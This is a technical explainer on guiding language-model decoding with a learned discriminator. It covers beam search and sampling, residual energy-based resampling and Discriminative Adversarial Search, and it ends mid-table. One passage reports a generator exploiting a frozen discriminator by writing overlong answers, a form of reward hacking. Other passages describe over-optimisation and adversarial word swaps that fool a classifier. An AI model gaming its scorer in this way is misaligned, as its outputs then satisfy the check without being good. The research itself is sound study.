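# Guiding Language-Model Decoding with a Learned Discriminator

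## How text generators choose words and what a discriminator adds

Discriminator-guided decoding generates text with two models. The generator is a language model that proposes text piece by piece. The discriminator is a classifier that outputs the probability that a human, rather than the generator, wrote a given text. This score helps determine which of the generator's proposals to keep, while the generator's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) stay fixed. Most of the early experiments, in news summarisation and in continuing passages of prose, date from 2018 to 2020. Reward models, which predict human preference or quality, are now often used in place of the discriminator.

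### Next-token prediction and exposure bias

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in a source x, such as the article to summarise or the sentence to translate, together with the prefix, the part of the output written so far. It then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole output y of T tokens is the product of these:

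P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

One special token means "stop", so the product also covers when to end the text. In open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, the only source is the opening passage.

Language models are trained on text that people wrote. At each position, the model receives the preceding words, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the word the person wrote next. When the model generates text, it receives its own earlier choices instead. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch exposure bias. They worried that one odd word would produce a prefix unlike anything in training, which would make the next prediction worse, and that these errors would accumulate.

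Whether errors compound in this way is disputed. If a model's average error per token is ε on human-written prefixes, its total error over T tokens should lie between Tε, with no compounding, and T²ε, in the worst case. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) measured this total for the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as it continued Wikipedia passages to a length of 512 tokens. The growth was close to quadratic, though the study had to use a second GPT-2 as a substitute for the "correct" probabilities. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had found almost no such effect. Replacing the model's own prefixes with human ones of up to 60 tokens changed the quality of the text that followed by less than one per cent, and the model recovered even from prefixes whose words had been shuffled.

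Part of the disagreement comes from how each team generated text. He and colleagues drew words at random from the model's probabilities. In Arora and colleagues' data, that method added the least error, 39% more than there would be without compounding, compared with 61% and 70% for two methods that search for probable text. The debate has since moved on to larger models. A popular version of the argument holds that if each token is wrong with probability e, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is under 1% when e = 0.01 and n = 500. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this assumes independent errors, whereas a model that rereads its own output can correct itself. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) describes the usual remedy as training the model on the situations its own choices lead to.

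### Greedy choice, beam search and sampling

A generator needs a decoding method to turn its probabilities into text. In *Generating Text from Language Models*, Amini, Cotterell and colleagues split every such method into a function that scores candidates and an algorithm that searches among them. To see how the main algorithms work, suppose a generator must continue "The dog" with exactly two more words.

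| First word | Second word, given the first | Most probable pair |
|---|---|---|
| ran (0.5) | home (0.4), away (0.35), off (0.25) | ran home: 0.20 |
| slept (0.4) | soundly (0.9), badly (0.1) | slept soundly: 0.36 |
| limped (0.1) | home (0.8), off (0.2) | limped home: 0.08 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It picks "ran" and then "home", a text with probability 0.20. It misses "slept soundly", which has probability 0.36, because it chooses the first token without considering how probable the continuations are.

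Beam search reduces the risk of a bad early choice by keeping several prefixes. With a beam of two, it keeps "ran" and "slept", extends both in every possible way, and retains the two best of the five results, "slept soundly" and "ran home". This takes more computing time, since a beam of k needs k runs of the generator at each step. The search can still miss good sequences. In this example, it discarded "limped" after one word and never computed its continuations.

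Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so "limped home" turns up 8% of the time. This is risky because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them wrong at any given point, and their tiny probabilities add up. Amini and colleagues calculate that if the bad tokens together hold 0.1% of the probability at each step, a text of 200 tokens has nearly a one-in-five chance of containing at least one. A single nonsensical word can then spoil everything after it.

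Two common methods cut off the tail. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 2 or p = 0.9, both methods drop "limped" and rescale the other probabilities, so that "ran" rises to 0.56 and "slept" to 0.44. The methods differ at the second word. After "slept", top-k still allows "badly", while nucleus sampling allows only "soundly". After "ran", top-k drops "off", a perfectly good choice, while nucleus sampling keeps all three words. Temperature is a softer control that divides the model's raw scores by a number t before they become probabilities. At t = 0.5, the chance of "limped" falls from 10% to about 2%. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson,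 Koller and colleagues, 2023) later proved that a suitable probability threshold guarantees that every remaining token could truly occur there. However, a threshold can also remove good words that are merely rare, such as "limped" in this example.

### When the most probable text is bad text

In machine translation, a more thorough search for the most probable output can produce worse translations. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) tested an exact search, which always finds the single most probable translation, on 2,169 English sentences with a German translation model. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty one. BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, fell from 30.3 with a beam of ten to 2.1 with exact search. Beam search had missed the most probable translation more than half the time, and those misses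 kept its translations usable.

The most probable text is often empty, largely because every token multiplies the total probability by a number below one. Twenty good tokens at 0.5 each come to about one in a million, so stopping at once wins even if its probability is only one in a hundred thousand. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that even a perfect model can have a bad output as its most probable one. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a tiny fraction of the training data consists instead of one of ten junk strings. If that fraction is more than about 8 in 10³⁰, a junk string is more probable than any single good abstract. A search for the most probable text would then return junk, even though random sampling would almost never produce it. They found that the empty text was the most probable output for 70.7% of prompts in LLaMA-7B,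 a general-purpose model from Meta, and for 16% and 7.7% in two versions tuned to follow instructions.

Near-certain tokens have the opposite effect, biasing the generator towards text that is too long. Suppose a summary has reached its natural end, and the generator gives "stop" a probability of 0.3 and a further sentence 0.7. If that sentence copies the article, its words may each have a probability of 0.99, so the probability of adding twenty of them is 0.7 × 0.99²⁰, or 0.57. If the generator then stops with probability 0.6, the padded summary is still more probable than the shorter one, at 0.34 to 0.30. In *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) found that unassisted summaries of news articles by UniLM, a leading summariser of 2019, were about 46 tokens longer than the human ones, which averaged 61 tokens.

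Holtzman and colleagues observed that each time GPT-2 repeats a phrase, the probability of repeating it again rises, so continuing a loop lowers the text's total probability only a little. When a large GPT-2 continued a story about unicorns, it wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over with a beam width of 32, and stopped without writing anything with a width of 64 or more.

Later models that follow instructions loop much less, but looping returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding on competition mathematics, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses and its larger teacher model in 4%. Raising the temperature removes most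 loops, but the answers remain longer than necessary. Loops of digits persist even at temperature 1, according to *Circular Reasoning* (2026).

Engineers have long corrected these faults with hand-written rules. A length penalty, in its simplest form, divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens. The twenty-token text above then scores −0.69 per token and beats the empty one, which scores −11.5. The penalty brought Stahlberg and Byrne's exact translations back to the right length, but they still scored slightly below those from ordinary beam search. Another rule forbids any sequence of three words from appearing twice. With this ban, UniLM repeated itself about as little as human summarisers do; without it, the share of repeated three-word sequences was about seven percentage points above theirs. But the ban applies regardless of meaning, so a summary can name the Bank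 of England only once.

### The discriminator and the three places it can act

A discriminator replaces such rules with a score learned from examples. It computes a number s for a text, which may be any size, and squashes it into a probability D = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that a human wrote the text. Training shows it human texts and the generator's texts for the same sources and minimises the logistic loss:

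loss = −log D(x, y) if a human wrote y
loss = −log(1 − D(x, y)) if the generator wrote y

When D is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a human summary and 2.3 for a machine summary, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. If the classifier is trained to its optimum on equal numbers of human and machine texts, s is the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability in human writing to its probability under the generator. The training examples determine what the classifier can judge. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020), Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues trained theirs on whole passages. Scialom and colleagues wanted scores for unfinished text, so they trained on every summary cut off after its first token, its second and so on.

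Reranking applies the discriminator's score D after the candidate texts are complete. In the dog example, suppose D is 0.3 for any text that begins with "ran", 0.15 for "slept" and 0.9 for "limped". Beam search finished with "slept soundly" and "ran home". Multiplying each text's probability by D gives 0.054 for "slept soundly" and 0.060 for "ran home", so reranking returns "ran home". It cannot return "limped home" because that text was not among the beam search results.

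Steering applies the discriminator's score during the search. After the first word, the products are 0.15 for "ran", 0.06 for "slept" and 0.09 for "limped", so a beam of two now keeps "limped" and drops "slept". One step later, "limped home" has the highest product, 0.072. Amini and colleagues derive a product of this form from Bayes' rule for classifiers of topic or tone. Steering finds texts that a search using the generator alone would have dropped. However, the discriminator has to score fragments of one or two words, which give it little evidence, and the search has many more chances to find text that the discriminator scores too highly, a failure known as over-optimisation.

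The discriminator's score can also serve as a reward for updating the generator's weights during training. This was the original idea, borrowed from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which had succeeded with images. In a GAN, the discriminator learns to separate real from generated examples, while the generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator classifies as real.

### Why text GANs disappointed

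Images consist of continuous values, so a GAN can pass the discriminator's gradients straight back into the generator. Words are discrete, so a word such as "ran" cannot be adjusted slightly. Text GANs therefore used reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score as a reward given only for complete sentences. To estimate how much each word contributed to the reward, SeqGAN (2017) completed each partial sentence several times at random and averaged the scores, but the resulting signal was sparse and noisy. The generators also tended towards mode collapse, producing a few safe sentences repeatedly.

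Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, tested whether text GANs were worth the effort. They searched 300 training configurations for their own text GAN and 50 for an ordinary language model, then varied the temperature of both. At any given level of variety, the ordinary model wrote better sentences. Earlier papers had missed this because they measured only quality, and a system that keeps repeating one good sentence scores well on quality. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap without clearly closing it.

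Using the discriminator during decoding avoids two problems with training text GANs. The search needs only the discriminator's score, so no gradients have to pass back through the words, and the generator cannot collapse because its weights never change. Scialom and colleagues gave the failure of text GANs as a reason for moving the discriminator to generation time.

Adversarial training has since returned in an altered form. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used answers from GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model, as the "real" examples, so their discriminator learned to tell a stronger model's answers from a weaker one's rather than human text from machine text. In almost all comparisons, human judges preferred the resulting model more than half the time and its rival less than 30% of the time. The discriminator had to keep learning alongside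 the generator. When the researchers froze it, the generator found a weakness after about 300 training steps and began to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens. This is a concern for decoding, where the discriminator is normally frozen. However, a discriminator that is constantly retrained on only the latest outputs can forget older faults. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, filled half of each training batch with earlier comparisons and gained one to two percentage points.

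### How researchers measure the result

Experiments on guided decoding often use five measures. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, is the share of the word sequences in a human reference that also appear in the output. BLEU, the usual score for translations, is the share of the output's word sequences that appear in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For example, a model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how closely the distribution of a large set of machine texts matches that of a large set of human texts. Human preference is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which readers choose one system's output over another's.

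The overlap scores are the weakest of these measures, because a source has many good summaries and the test usually includes only one. Against the reference "The dog limped home", the sentence "The dog ran home" matches three words out of four but leaves out the injury, while "The injured animal made it back" keeps the meaning but matches only "the". Training a summariser directly on ROUGE, as Paulus and colleagues did in 2017, raised the score without improving the summaries. Perplexity can also mislead when researchers apply it to generated text. The repetitive loops that beam search produces have extremely low perplexity, so Holtzman and colleagues argue that the target should be the perplexity of human writing, not the minimum.

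## Resampling whole passages with a residual energy-based model

In 2020, researchers at Facebook AI Research and Harvard showed how to use a discriminator's score to correct the generator's probabilities. The generator writes many complete continuations of a passage, the discriminator scores each one, and a weighted random draw picks the output. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) presented the method briefly, and Bakhtin and colleagues added a long study of how discriminators perform on unfamiliar text. Wang and Ou had already used the formula for speech recognition in 2018.

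### Why an ideal discriminator supplies the missing factor

Take a fixed opening passage and a possible continuation y. Let P_h(y) be the probability that a human would continue with y, and P_g(y) the probability that the generator would. If training uses equal numbers of human and machine texts, y turns up as a human example in proportion to P_h(y) and as a machine example in proportion to P_g(y). Its expected contribution to the logistic loss is then

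−P_h(y) log D(y) − P_g(y) log(1 − D(y))

To find the value of D(y) that makes this smallest, set the derivative to zero. That gives P_h(y)/D(y) = P_g(y)/(1 − D(y)), and therefore

D(y) = P_h(y) / (P_h(y) + P_g(y))

The odds that a human wrote y, D/(1 − D), are thus P_h(y)/P_g(y). The discriminator's raw score s is the logarithm of these odds, which gives the log-ratio mentioned earlier:

s(y) = log P_h(y) − log P_g(y)

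The energy E(y) is this score with its sign reversed, so low energy means human-like. Substituting −E for s and rearranging gives the central formula:

P_g(y) × exp(−E(y)) = P_h(y)

Suppose humans write a continuation three times as often as the generator does. The ideal discriminator gives it D = 0.75, which is odds of three to one, and multiplying the generator's probability by three gives the human probability. The model is called residual because the energy only has to represent the generator's errors.

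A real discriminator is not ideal, so the products do not add up to exactly one. Turning them into proper probabilities means dividing by their sum over every possible continuation, called the partition function, Z. With a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, that sum has about 10¹⁸⁸ terms. Maximum likelihood, the most direct way of fitting an energy to data, needs Z or samples from the corrected model at every training step, but training a classifier needs neither. Statisticians call this approach noise-contrastive estimation. It learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from "noise" with a known distribution, and here the noise is the generator's own output. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, derive the general case, in which training uses ν noise samples for every real one. The log-odds then shift by log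 ν, which is the same for every text and so does not change the relative probabilities of continuations.

The result holds only if the generator gives some probability to every text that a human might write, because no factor can turn zero into a positive number. (In mathematical terms, the two distributions need the same support.) The classifier must also have enough capacity to represent the log-ratio after any opening, and it needs unlimited training data. Dai and Du add that, in practice, the noise should be close to the data. If the two are easy to tell apart, the classifier succeeds by using crude differences and learns little about the data.

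### Drawing, scoring and resampling

Knowing the energy does not by itself produce text, because nobody can list all the continuations and draw from the corrected probabilities. Deng and colleagues used importance resampling instead:

1. Draw n complete continuations from the generator.
2. Score each one with the discriminator to get its negative energy, −E.
3. Pick one at random, with probability proportional to exp(−E).

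Suppose n is 3 and the negative energies are 2, 0 and −1, which correspond to D values of 88%, 50% and 27%. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 8.76. The first continuation therefore becomes the output about 84% of the time, the second 11% and the third 4%.

These weights leave out the generator's probability because sampling in the first step already accounts for it. A continuation that is twice as probable is drawn twice as often, so multiplying by its probability again would count it twice. Beam search selects candidates by a fixed rule instead of sampling them, which is why the earlier dog example multiplied the two scores.

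As n grows, the outputs approach exact samples from the corrected distribution. With a finite n, the method cannot output a good text that the generator did not draw. For their tests with human readers, the researchers drew 10,000 continuations for each opening, which means generating 400,000 tokens to output 40. They also used top-k sampling with k = 10, which breaks the first condition above because any human text with a token outside the top ten has probability zero. Deng and colleagues therefore claim exact sampling only without top-k.

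Chen, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Adding A Filter Based on The Discriminator to Improve Unconditional Text Generation*, used the same ratio with less computation. Their filter processes one sentence at a time and accepts it with probability c × D/(1 − D), or always if that exceeds one, where c is the share of sentences to keep. To test the filter, they trained a new classifier to tell the accepted sentences from human ones. On image captions of about 11 words, the classifier's error rate was 32.5% without the filter and 40.8% when the filter kept one sentence in five. An error rate of 50% would be no better than guessing. On longer news sentences, the error rate rose from 31.2% to 37.0%.

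### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text

The correction depends on the discriminator's accuracy, so Bakhtin and colleagues measured that first. They used 160-token passages from fiction books, news articles and Wikipedia. Typically, the first 120 or 140 tokens were human-written, and the rest were either the original ending or one written by the generator, a transformer language model with 203 million parameters. The machine-written text in the test came from a second generator with the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

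A discriminator of the same size as the generator was right 91.7% of the time on books, 88.4% on news and 76.4% on Wikipedia, the smallest corpus, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier that only summed a learned weight for each word was right 56% to 60% of the time, so most of the evidence lay in how the words fitted together. The generator's own probability, used as a detector, did little better than chance, at 57.1% on books, 50.8% on news and 50.5% on Wikipedia. It therefore contained almost no sign of the faults that a separate classifier could easily detect. The length of the opening also matters, as a later section explains.

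Accuracy fell sharply when the subject matter changed:

| Discriminator trained on | Tested on books | Tested on news | Tested on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 91.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| News | 60.6% | 88.4% | 65.5% |
| Wikipedia | 70.9% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| All three | 90.4% | 88.5% | 80.9% |

Training on all three corpora reversed nearly all of the decline. A larger discriminator that processed each passage in both directions did better still, scoring 94.1% on both books and news.

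Changing the generator did less harm, provided that the discriminator had trained on the generator whose text was harder to detect. A discriminator trained on text from a small transformer scored 87.9% on such text and 86.5% on text from an older type of network. One trained on the older network's text scored 92.9% on that kind of text but 81.2% on the transformer's.

In the hardest test, both the corpus and the generator were new to the discriminator. Bakhtin and colleagues tested the large discriminator, trained on all three corpora, on web pages and GPT-2 output. Its accuracy was between 55% and 66%, depending on the size of the GPT-2 model, when GPT-2 sampled without restriction, and between 79% and 93% when GPT-2 used top-k sampling. Further training on each model's own output raised every figure to at least 95%. A discriminator is therefore specific to the generator, subject and sampling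 method it was trained on, and a team that replaces its generator will probably need to retrain the discriminator.

### Perplexity and human preference

Measuring the perplexity of the corrected model requires Z after all. The researchers estimated it from 100,000 sampled continuations, which gave a narrow range instead of a single number. For the last token of a passage, they could try every word in the vocabulary and calculate the exact value, and there the estimates agreed well with it. These are the results on news:

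| System | Parameters | 12-layer generator | 24-layer generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 203 million | 17.57 | 14.89 |
| One larger ordinary language model | 408 million | 15.74 | 13.92 |
| Generator with left-to-right discriminator | 406 million | 15.57–15.58 | 13.81–13.82 |
| Generator with two-directional discriminator | 328 million | 14.61–14.64 | 13.01–13.03 |

The important comparison is with the larger ordinary model, because any system improves with more parameters. A discriminator that read from left to right gained almost nothing over that model. Discriminators that read in both directions gave a real improvement. They could judge each word using the words after it, which a generator cannot do while it is writing. On the book data, the best corrected model lowered perplexity from 18.14 to about 15.2, but its discriminator had started from a model trained on additional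 text, so the method does not account for all of the improvement.

Readers slightly preferred the corrected systems' text. For each of 333 news openings, three crowd workers compared two continuations, and the one with more votes won. The systems with two-directional discriminators beat the plain generator for 56.3% and 58.9% of the openings, and the larger ordinary model for 57.9% and 59.9%. The system with the left-to-right discriminator beat the plain generator for 52.9%, which could easily be chance. Readers did not prefer the larger ordinary model to the smaller one, even though its perplexity was nearly two points lower; it won only 46.8% of their comparisons. Human endings beat the strongest corrected system only 55.2% of the time, but the continuations were just 40 tokens long, which left little room for mistakes.

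The researchers then tested the outputs on a second discriminator, which had played no part in choosing them and was trained on text from a different set of generators. It classified 17.8% of the plain generator's continuations as human and 31.8% of the resampled ones, so the method had not merely exploited the quirks of a single classifier. But the second discriminator still identified more than two thirds of the resampled continuations as machine-generated. It was also a bidirectional transformer trained on the same kind of task as the first, so the two could well have shared some weaknesses.

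Resampling also made the texts slightly less repetitive. Most of the continuations with the highest energy, which the resampling step almost never picks, repeated themselves. After the words "a legally binding and" in one news passage, the generator gave a probability of 0.39 to "binding" as the next word and 0.33 to "legally". The corrected model lowered these to 0.18 and 0.17. The resampled texts still repeated phrases more often than human writing did.

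Some of the system's choices were plainly bad. Given an opening introducing a local newspaper's track and field rankings, it ended the article and began another about a rumoured HTC phone. All three readers preferred the larger ordinary model's continuation, which stayed with school sports. The human passages in this corpus also run from one article into the next, so a sudden change of subject was probably weak evidence that a machine had written the text.

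### A classifier of machine habits

The discriminator failed most seriously when Bakhtin and colleagues gave it text that neither a human nor the generator would write. It assigned lower energy to blocks of random text than to real text, meaning that it rated the random text as more human-like.

This happens because the loss function treats the two classes symmetrically. A classifier can separate them by learning the patterns of human writing, or by learning the patterns of the generator's writing and labeling everything else human. The second is much easier because the generator's patterns are simpler. Random text has none of them, so the classifier may label it human.

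A second test showed that a few word replacements can fool such a classifier. The researchers took a Wikipedia article about the English actor Robert Boulter and gave it a machine-written ending, in which he starred alongside Chris Elliott and later graduated with a degree in drama. They then used the classifier's gradients to find the five word replacements that would raise the ending's score most. Chris Elliott became "Gor Trem", and the clause about his studies became "After Health with a degree in edited". The score rose from −0.77 to 0.00. The real ending had scored −0.25, so the discriminator now scored the garbled ending above the human one. The passage's perplexity under the generator rose from 20.77 to 117.30. Five replacements in the real ending lowered its score from −0.25 to −0.78.

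The problem extended beyond the examples found by search. Across the Wikipedia test set, replacing words or swapping neighbouring ones lowered the energy on average, so the model scored the damaged human text as more human-like than the original. The effect was concentrated near the ends of the passages, where machine text had appeared during training.

### When the generator's probability protects the result

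Bakhtin and colleagues replied that the discriminator was meant to be used only with the generator. The corrected model multiplies the discriminator's factor by the generator's probability, which is almost zero for nonsense. The energy therefore only has to be accurate for texts that the generator might plausibly write.

The Boulter passage shows how strong this protection can be. If the perplexity figures cover the 40 tokens of the ending, the five replacements made the ending less probable by a factor of (117.30/20.77)⁴⁰, or about 10³⁰. The higher discriminator score multiplies the text's weight by only exp(0.77), or about 2.2. The generator would practically never draw this text, so resampling would not return it.

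The protection is weaker against bad text that is merely uncommon. Suppose one draw in 10,000 has some fault, and the discriminator overrates these texts by 9.2 points but scores everything else about right. Since exp(9.2) is roughly 10,000, the faulty texts will make up about half of the output. In general, a fault that starts out in one of every N draws stays rare only while the discriminator overrates it by less than ln N.

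The argument fails when candidates are not random draws from the generator. Editing a finished text to raise its score, as the researchers did with the Boulter passage, removes the generator from the process, and so does a search that ranks texts by the discriminator alone. Best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring text from a pool of n samples, also favours the discriminator's mistakes when the pool is very large, because a larger pool includes rarer texts and the final choice does not penalise them for being rare.

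Putting more weight on the discriminator has a similar effect. Doubling all the scores in the earlier example to 4, 0 and −2 raises the first continuation's chance from 84% to 98%, but it also doubles any error in the scores. The derivation doesn't justify this extra weight, because an ideal discriminator's score already has the right scale.

### Why a weak generator defeats the method

A weak generator rarely produces a continuation worth choosing, and Deng and colleagues call searching with one "catastrophically inefficient". If one continuation in a million is good, a pool of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. For a generator that picks every token uniformly at random, the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the length of the text.

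A weak generator also makes the discriminator's training less effective. If the generator's output is full of obvious errors, the discriminator can reach a low loss by spotting them, without learning finer distinctions. It will then reject the worst candidates but be unable to tell mediocre ones from good ones. This is the practical reason Dai and Du advise that the noise should be close to the data.

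### Residual correction since 2020

Today's much stronger generators satisfy that requirement better, but they also leave a discriminator less to correct. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) makes this trade-off precise. Its discriminator decides whether to flag each block of k tokens. The discriminator's advantage, α, is the rate at which it flags the model's text minus the rate at which it flags human text. Multiplying the probability of every flagged block by exp(−α), and rescaling, is guaranteed to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model by at least α²/4 per block. This divergence is the average of log P_h − log P_g over human text, and a lower value means the model is closer to human text.

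That guarantee is modest. A discriminator that is right 88% of the time on balanced data has an advantage of 0.76, so the guaranteed improvement is about 0.14 per block. In the 2020 experiments, perplexity fell from 17.57 to about 14.6, which is an improvement of roughly 7 on the same scale for 40 tokens. Those experiments used graded scores, which carry far more information than yes-or-no judgments.

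Cao and Vempala's main theorem shows that if a model of a suitable size minimises the ordinary next-token loss, no discriminator below a given size can have more than a chosen small advantage over it. If one did, a slightly larger model could build in the correction and reach a lower loss, so next-token training alone would already have found the improvement. The proof covers recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and assumes that training finds the minimum. The theorem still fits the 2020 results, in which a left-to-right discriminator gained almost nothing over a larger generator.

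The method helps more when the generator has a known structural weakness. Diffusion language models start with a fully masked text and fill in many tokens at once, choosing each independently. Given two blanks for a city's name, such a model might combine "New York" and "Los Angeles" into "New Angeles". In *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation*, Xu, Geffner and colleagues (2024) corrected this with the same formula, drawing several complete fillings at a step and resampling them by energy. Perplexity on web text fell from 23.83 to 21.52 with an energy trained as a classifier, and to 17.58 when an ordinary left-to-right language model supplied the energy. The left-to-right model scored 17.56 by itself, so the correction recovered what independent filling had lost but did not improve on that model. The practical gain was speed, because the corrected model needed fewer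 steps and wrote text of the same quality about 1.3 times as fast as earlier diffusion models.

Selecting candidates by energy can also have almost no effect. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) tests this on a small transformer that produces its own energy score. Choosing the lowest-energy of eight candidates reduced perplexity by 0.020%, from 44.189 to 44.180, while averaging the eight reduced it by 0.094%. Other recent work uses energies before the text is complete. *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025) applies the residual formula to a model's hidden reasoning steps, and *OpenEBFM* (2026) describes a single transformer with one output for energies and another for tokens.

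The formula's most widely used descendant is preference tuning, the stage of training that adapts a language model to what people like. Developers usually want a model that earns a high reward r(y) without straying far from the original model, P₀. Dai and Du show that the best solution is

P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

This is a residual energy-based model with r/λ in place of −E. λ sets the penalty for straying from the original model, and a small λ acts like the extra weight on the discriminator described above. An ideal discriminator's score has a natural scale, but developers have to choose λ. Direct preference optimisation, a common tuning method, fits the formula to pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. Training puts the correction into the model's weights,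 so the model can write a single answer where resampling would need a pool of thousands.

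## Reranking at every beam-search step in Discriminative Adversarial Search

Discriminative Adversarial Search (DAS), which Scialom and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, is a beam search for writing summaries. After every token, the discriminator's score helps determine which prefixes are kept, whereas in resampling the generator finishes thousands of texts before the discriminator scores any of them. The search is adversarial because it looks for summaries that the discriminator will classify as human-written. It uses no hand-written rules about length or repetition.

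### Training on every prefix

Scialom and colleagues trained their discriminator on CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news articles paired with bullet-point summaries by professional writers. Articles average 811 tokens and summaries 61. For each article, the generator wrote a second summary. The researchers labelled every prefix of the professional's summary "human" and every prefix of the generator's summary "machine". The loss for a summary is the sum of the logistic losses on its prefixes.

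The classifier reads from left to right, so a single pass over a summary produces a prediction after every token. About 135,000 training summaries of 60 to 70 tokens each provided roughly nine million labelled prefixes. Training took a little over eight hours on one graphics card.

The label records whether a human or the model wrote a prefix, and many short prefixes occur in both classes. Suppose that, for some type of article, 30% of human summaries and 60% of generated ones begin with "The". The loss is smallest when D gives that opening a score of 30/(30 + 60), or one third. A well-trained classifier therefore gives scores closer to 0.5 at the start of a summary, when it has little evidence, and closer to 0 or 1 later. The discriminator's accuracy rose from 65% after one token to 98% after 140.

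The discriminator's machine-written training examples were the summaries that the generator predicted, one per article, whereas Deng and colleagues had used random draws from the generator's probabilities. The DAS discriminator thus learned to tell human summaries from the generator's high-probability outputs, so its score does not estimate P_h/P_g. Multiplying that score by the generator's probability does not recover the human distribution, even in theory. DAS searches for a good summary and is not meant to sample from a corrected model.

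### One step of the search

The search has three main settings. B is the number of prefixes it keeps, K is the number of candidates it passes to the discriminator, and α is the weight on the discriminator's score. Starting from an empty summary, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Extend each surviving prefix with every token in the vocabulary, and compute log P, the generator's log-probability for the whole extended prefix.
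2. Keep the K candidates with the highest log P.
3. Run the discriminator on each of those K candidates to get D.
4. Compute S = log P + α log D for each.
5. Keep the B candidates with the highest S.
6. Stop once B summaries have ended, or at a maximum length.

Limiting the candidates to K saves computation. One run of the generator gives the probability of every possible next token, but the discriminator must score each candidate separately. With five surviving prefixes and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, each step would need 150,000 discriminator scores. Setting K to 10 reduces this to 10 scores. K must also be larger than B for the discriminator to influence the search. If both are 5, all five candidates survive whatever their scores.

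The effect of α is easiest to see with three candidates competing for one place:

| Candidate | log P | D | log D | S at α = 0.5 | S at α = 1 | S at α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0.10 | −2.30 | **−5.15** | −6.30 | −15.51 |
| B | −5 | 0.60 | −0.51 | −5.26 | **−5.51** | −7.55 |
| C | −7 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −7.01 | −7.01 | **−7.05** |

The generator gives candidate A the highest probability, but the discriminator gives it only a 10% chance of being human-written. A wins narrowly at α = 0.5. Candidate B, a compromise, wins for any α between about 0.56 and 4. At α = 5, the search picks candidate C, which has one-twentieth of A's probability under the generator.

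C's score hardly changes across the table. Since D is a probability, log D is never positive, so the discriminator's term can only lower a score. C wins at α = 5 because the penalties on A and B have grown. Once D rates a text as almost certainly human, a higher rating makes little difference. Raising D from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to log D.

The resampling formula instead uses the odds, D/(1 − D), which have no upper limit, so the same rise in D from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds. If the three candidates were ranked by log P plus the log-odds, with a weight of one, C would win with −2.40, against −4.59 for B. Using log D is more cautious because a text that the classifier wrongly scores as certainly human avoids a penalty but gets no bonus.

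In the formula, log P adds up over the whole prefix, while log D applies only to the current prefix. A low discriminator score after three tokens therefore no longer counts if the prefix stays in the beam and its score recovers at the fourth. But if the search drops the prefix after three tokens, it cannot recover, even if its continuations would have scored well.

Systems for mathematical reasoning later adopted the same loop but applied it to whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a version in which the generator proposes K partial solutions, a verifier scores them, and the best b each produce K/b continuations. This version ranks candidates by the verifier's score alone, whereas DAS also includes log P, so a high generator probability can offset a low discriminator score.

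### Varying K and α

To choose the settings, Scialom and colleagues ran trials with a smaller summariser of 110 million parameters, using the same design for the discriminator. They averaged the results over three random sets of 1,000 articles. BLEU-1 is BLEU computed on single words. The last three columns give the difference from human summaries, so zero is ideal:

| K | α | BLEU-1 | Extra length (tokens) | Extra repeated three-word sequences (points) | Shortfall in words not in the article (points) |
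|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 0 | 27.70 | 9.84 | 21.49 | 11.71 |
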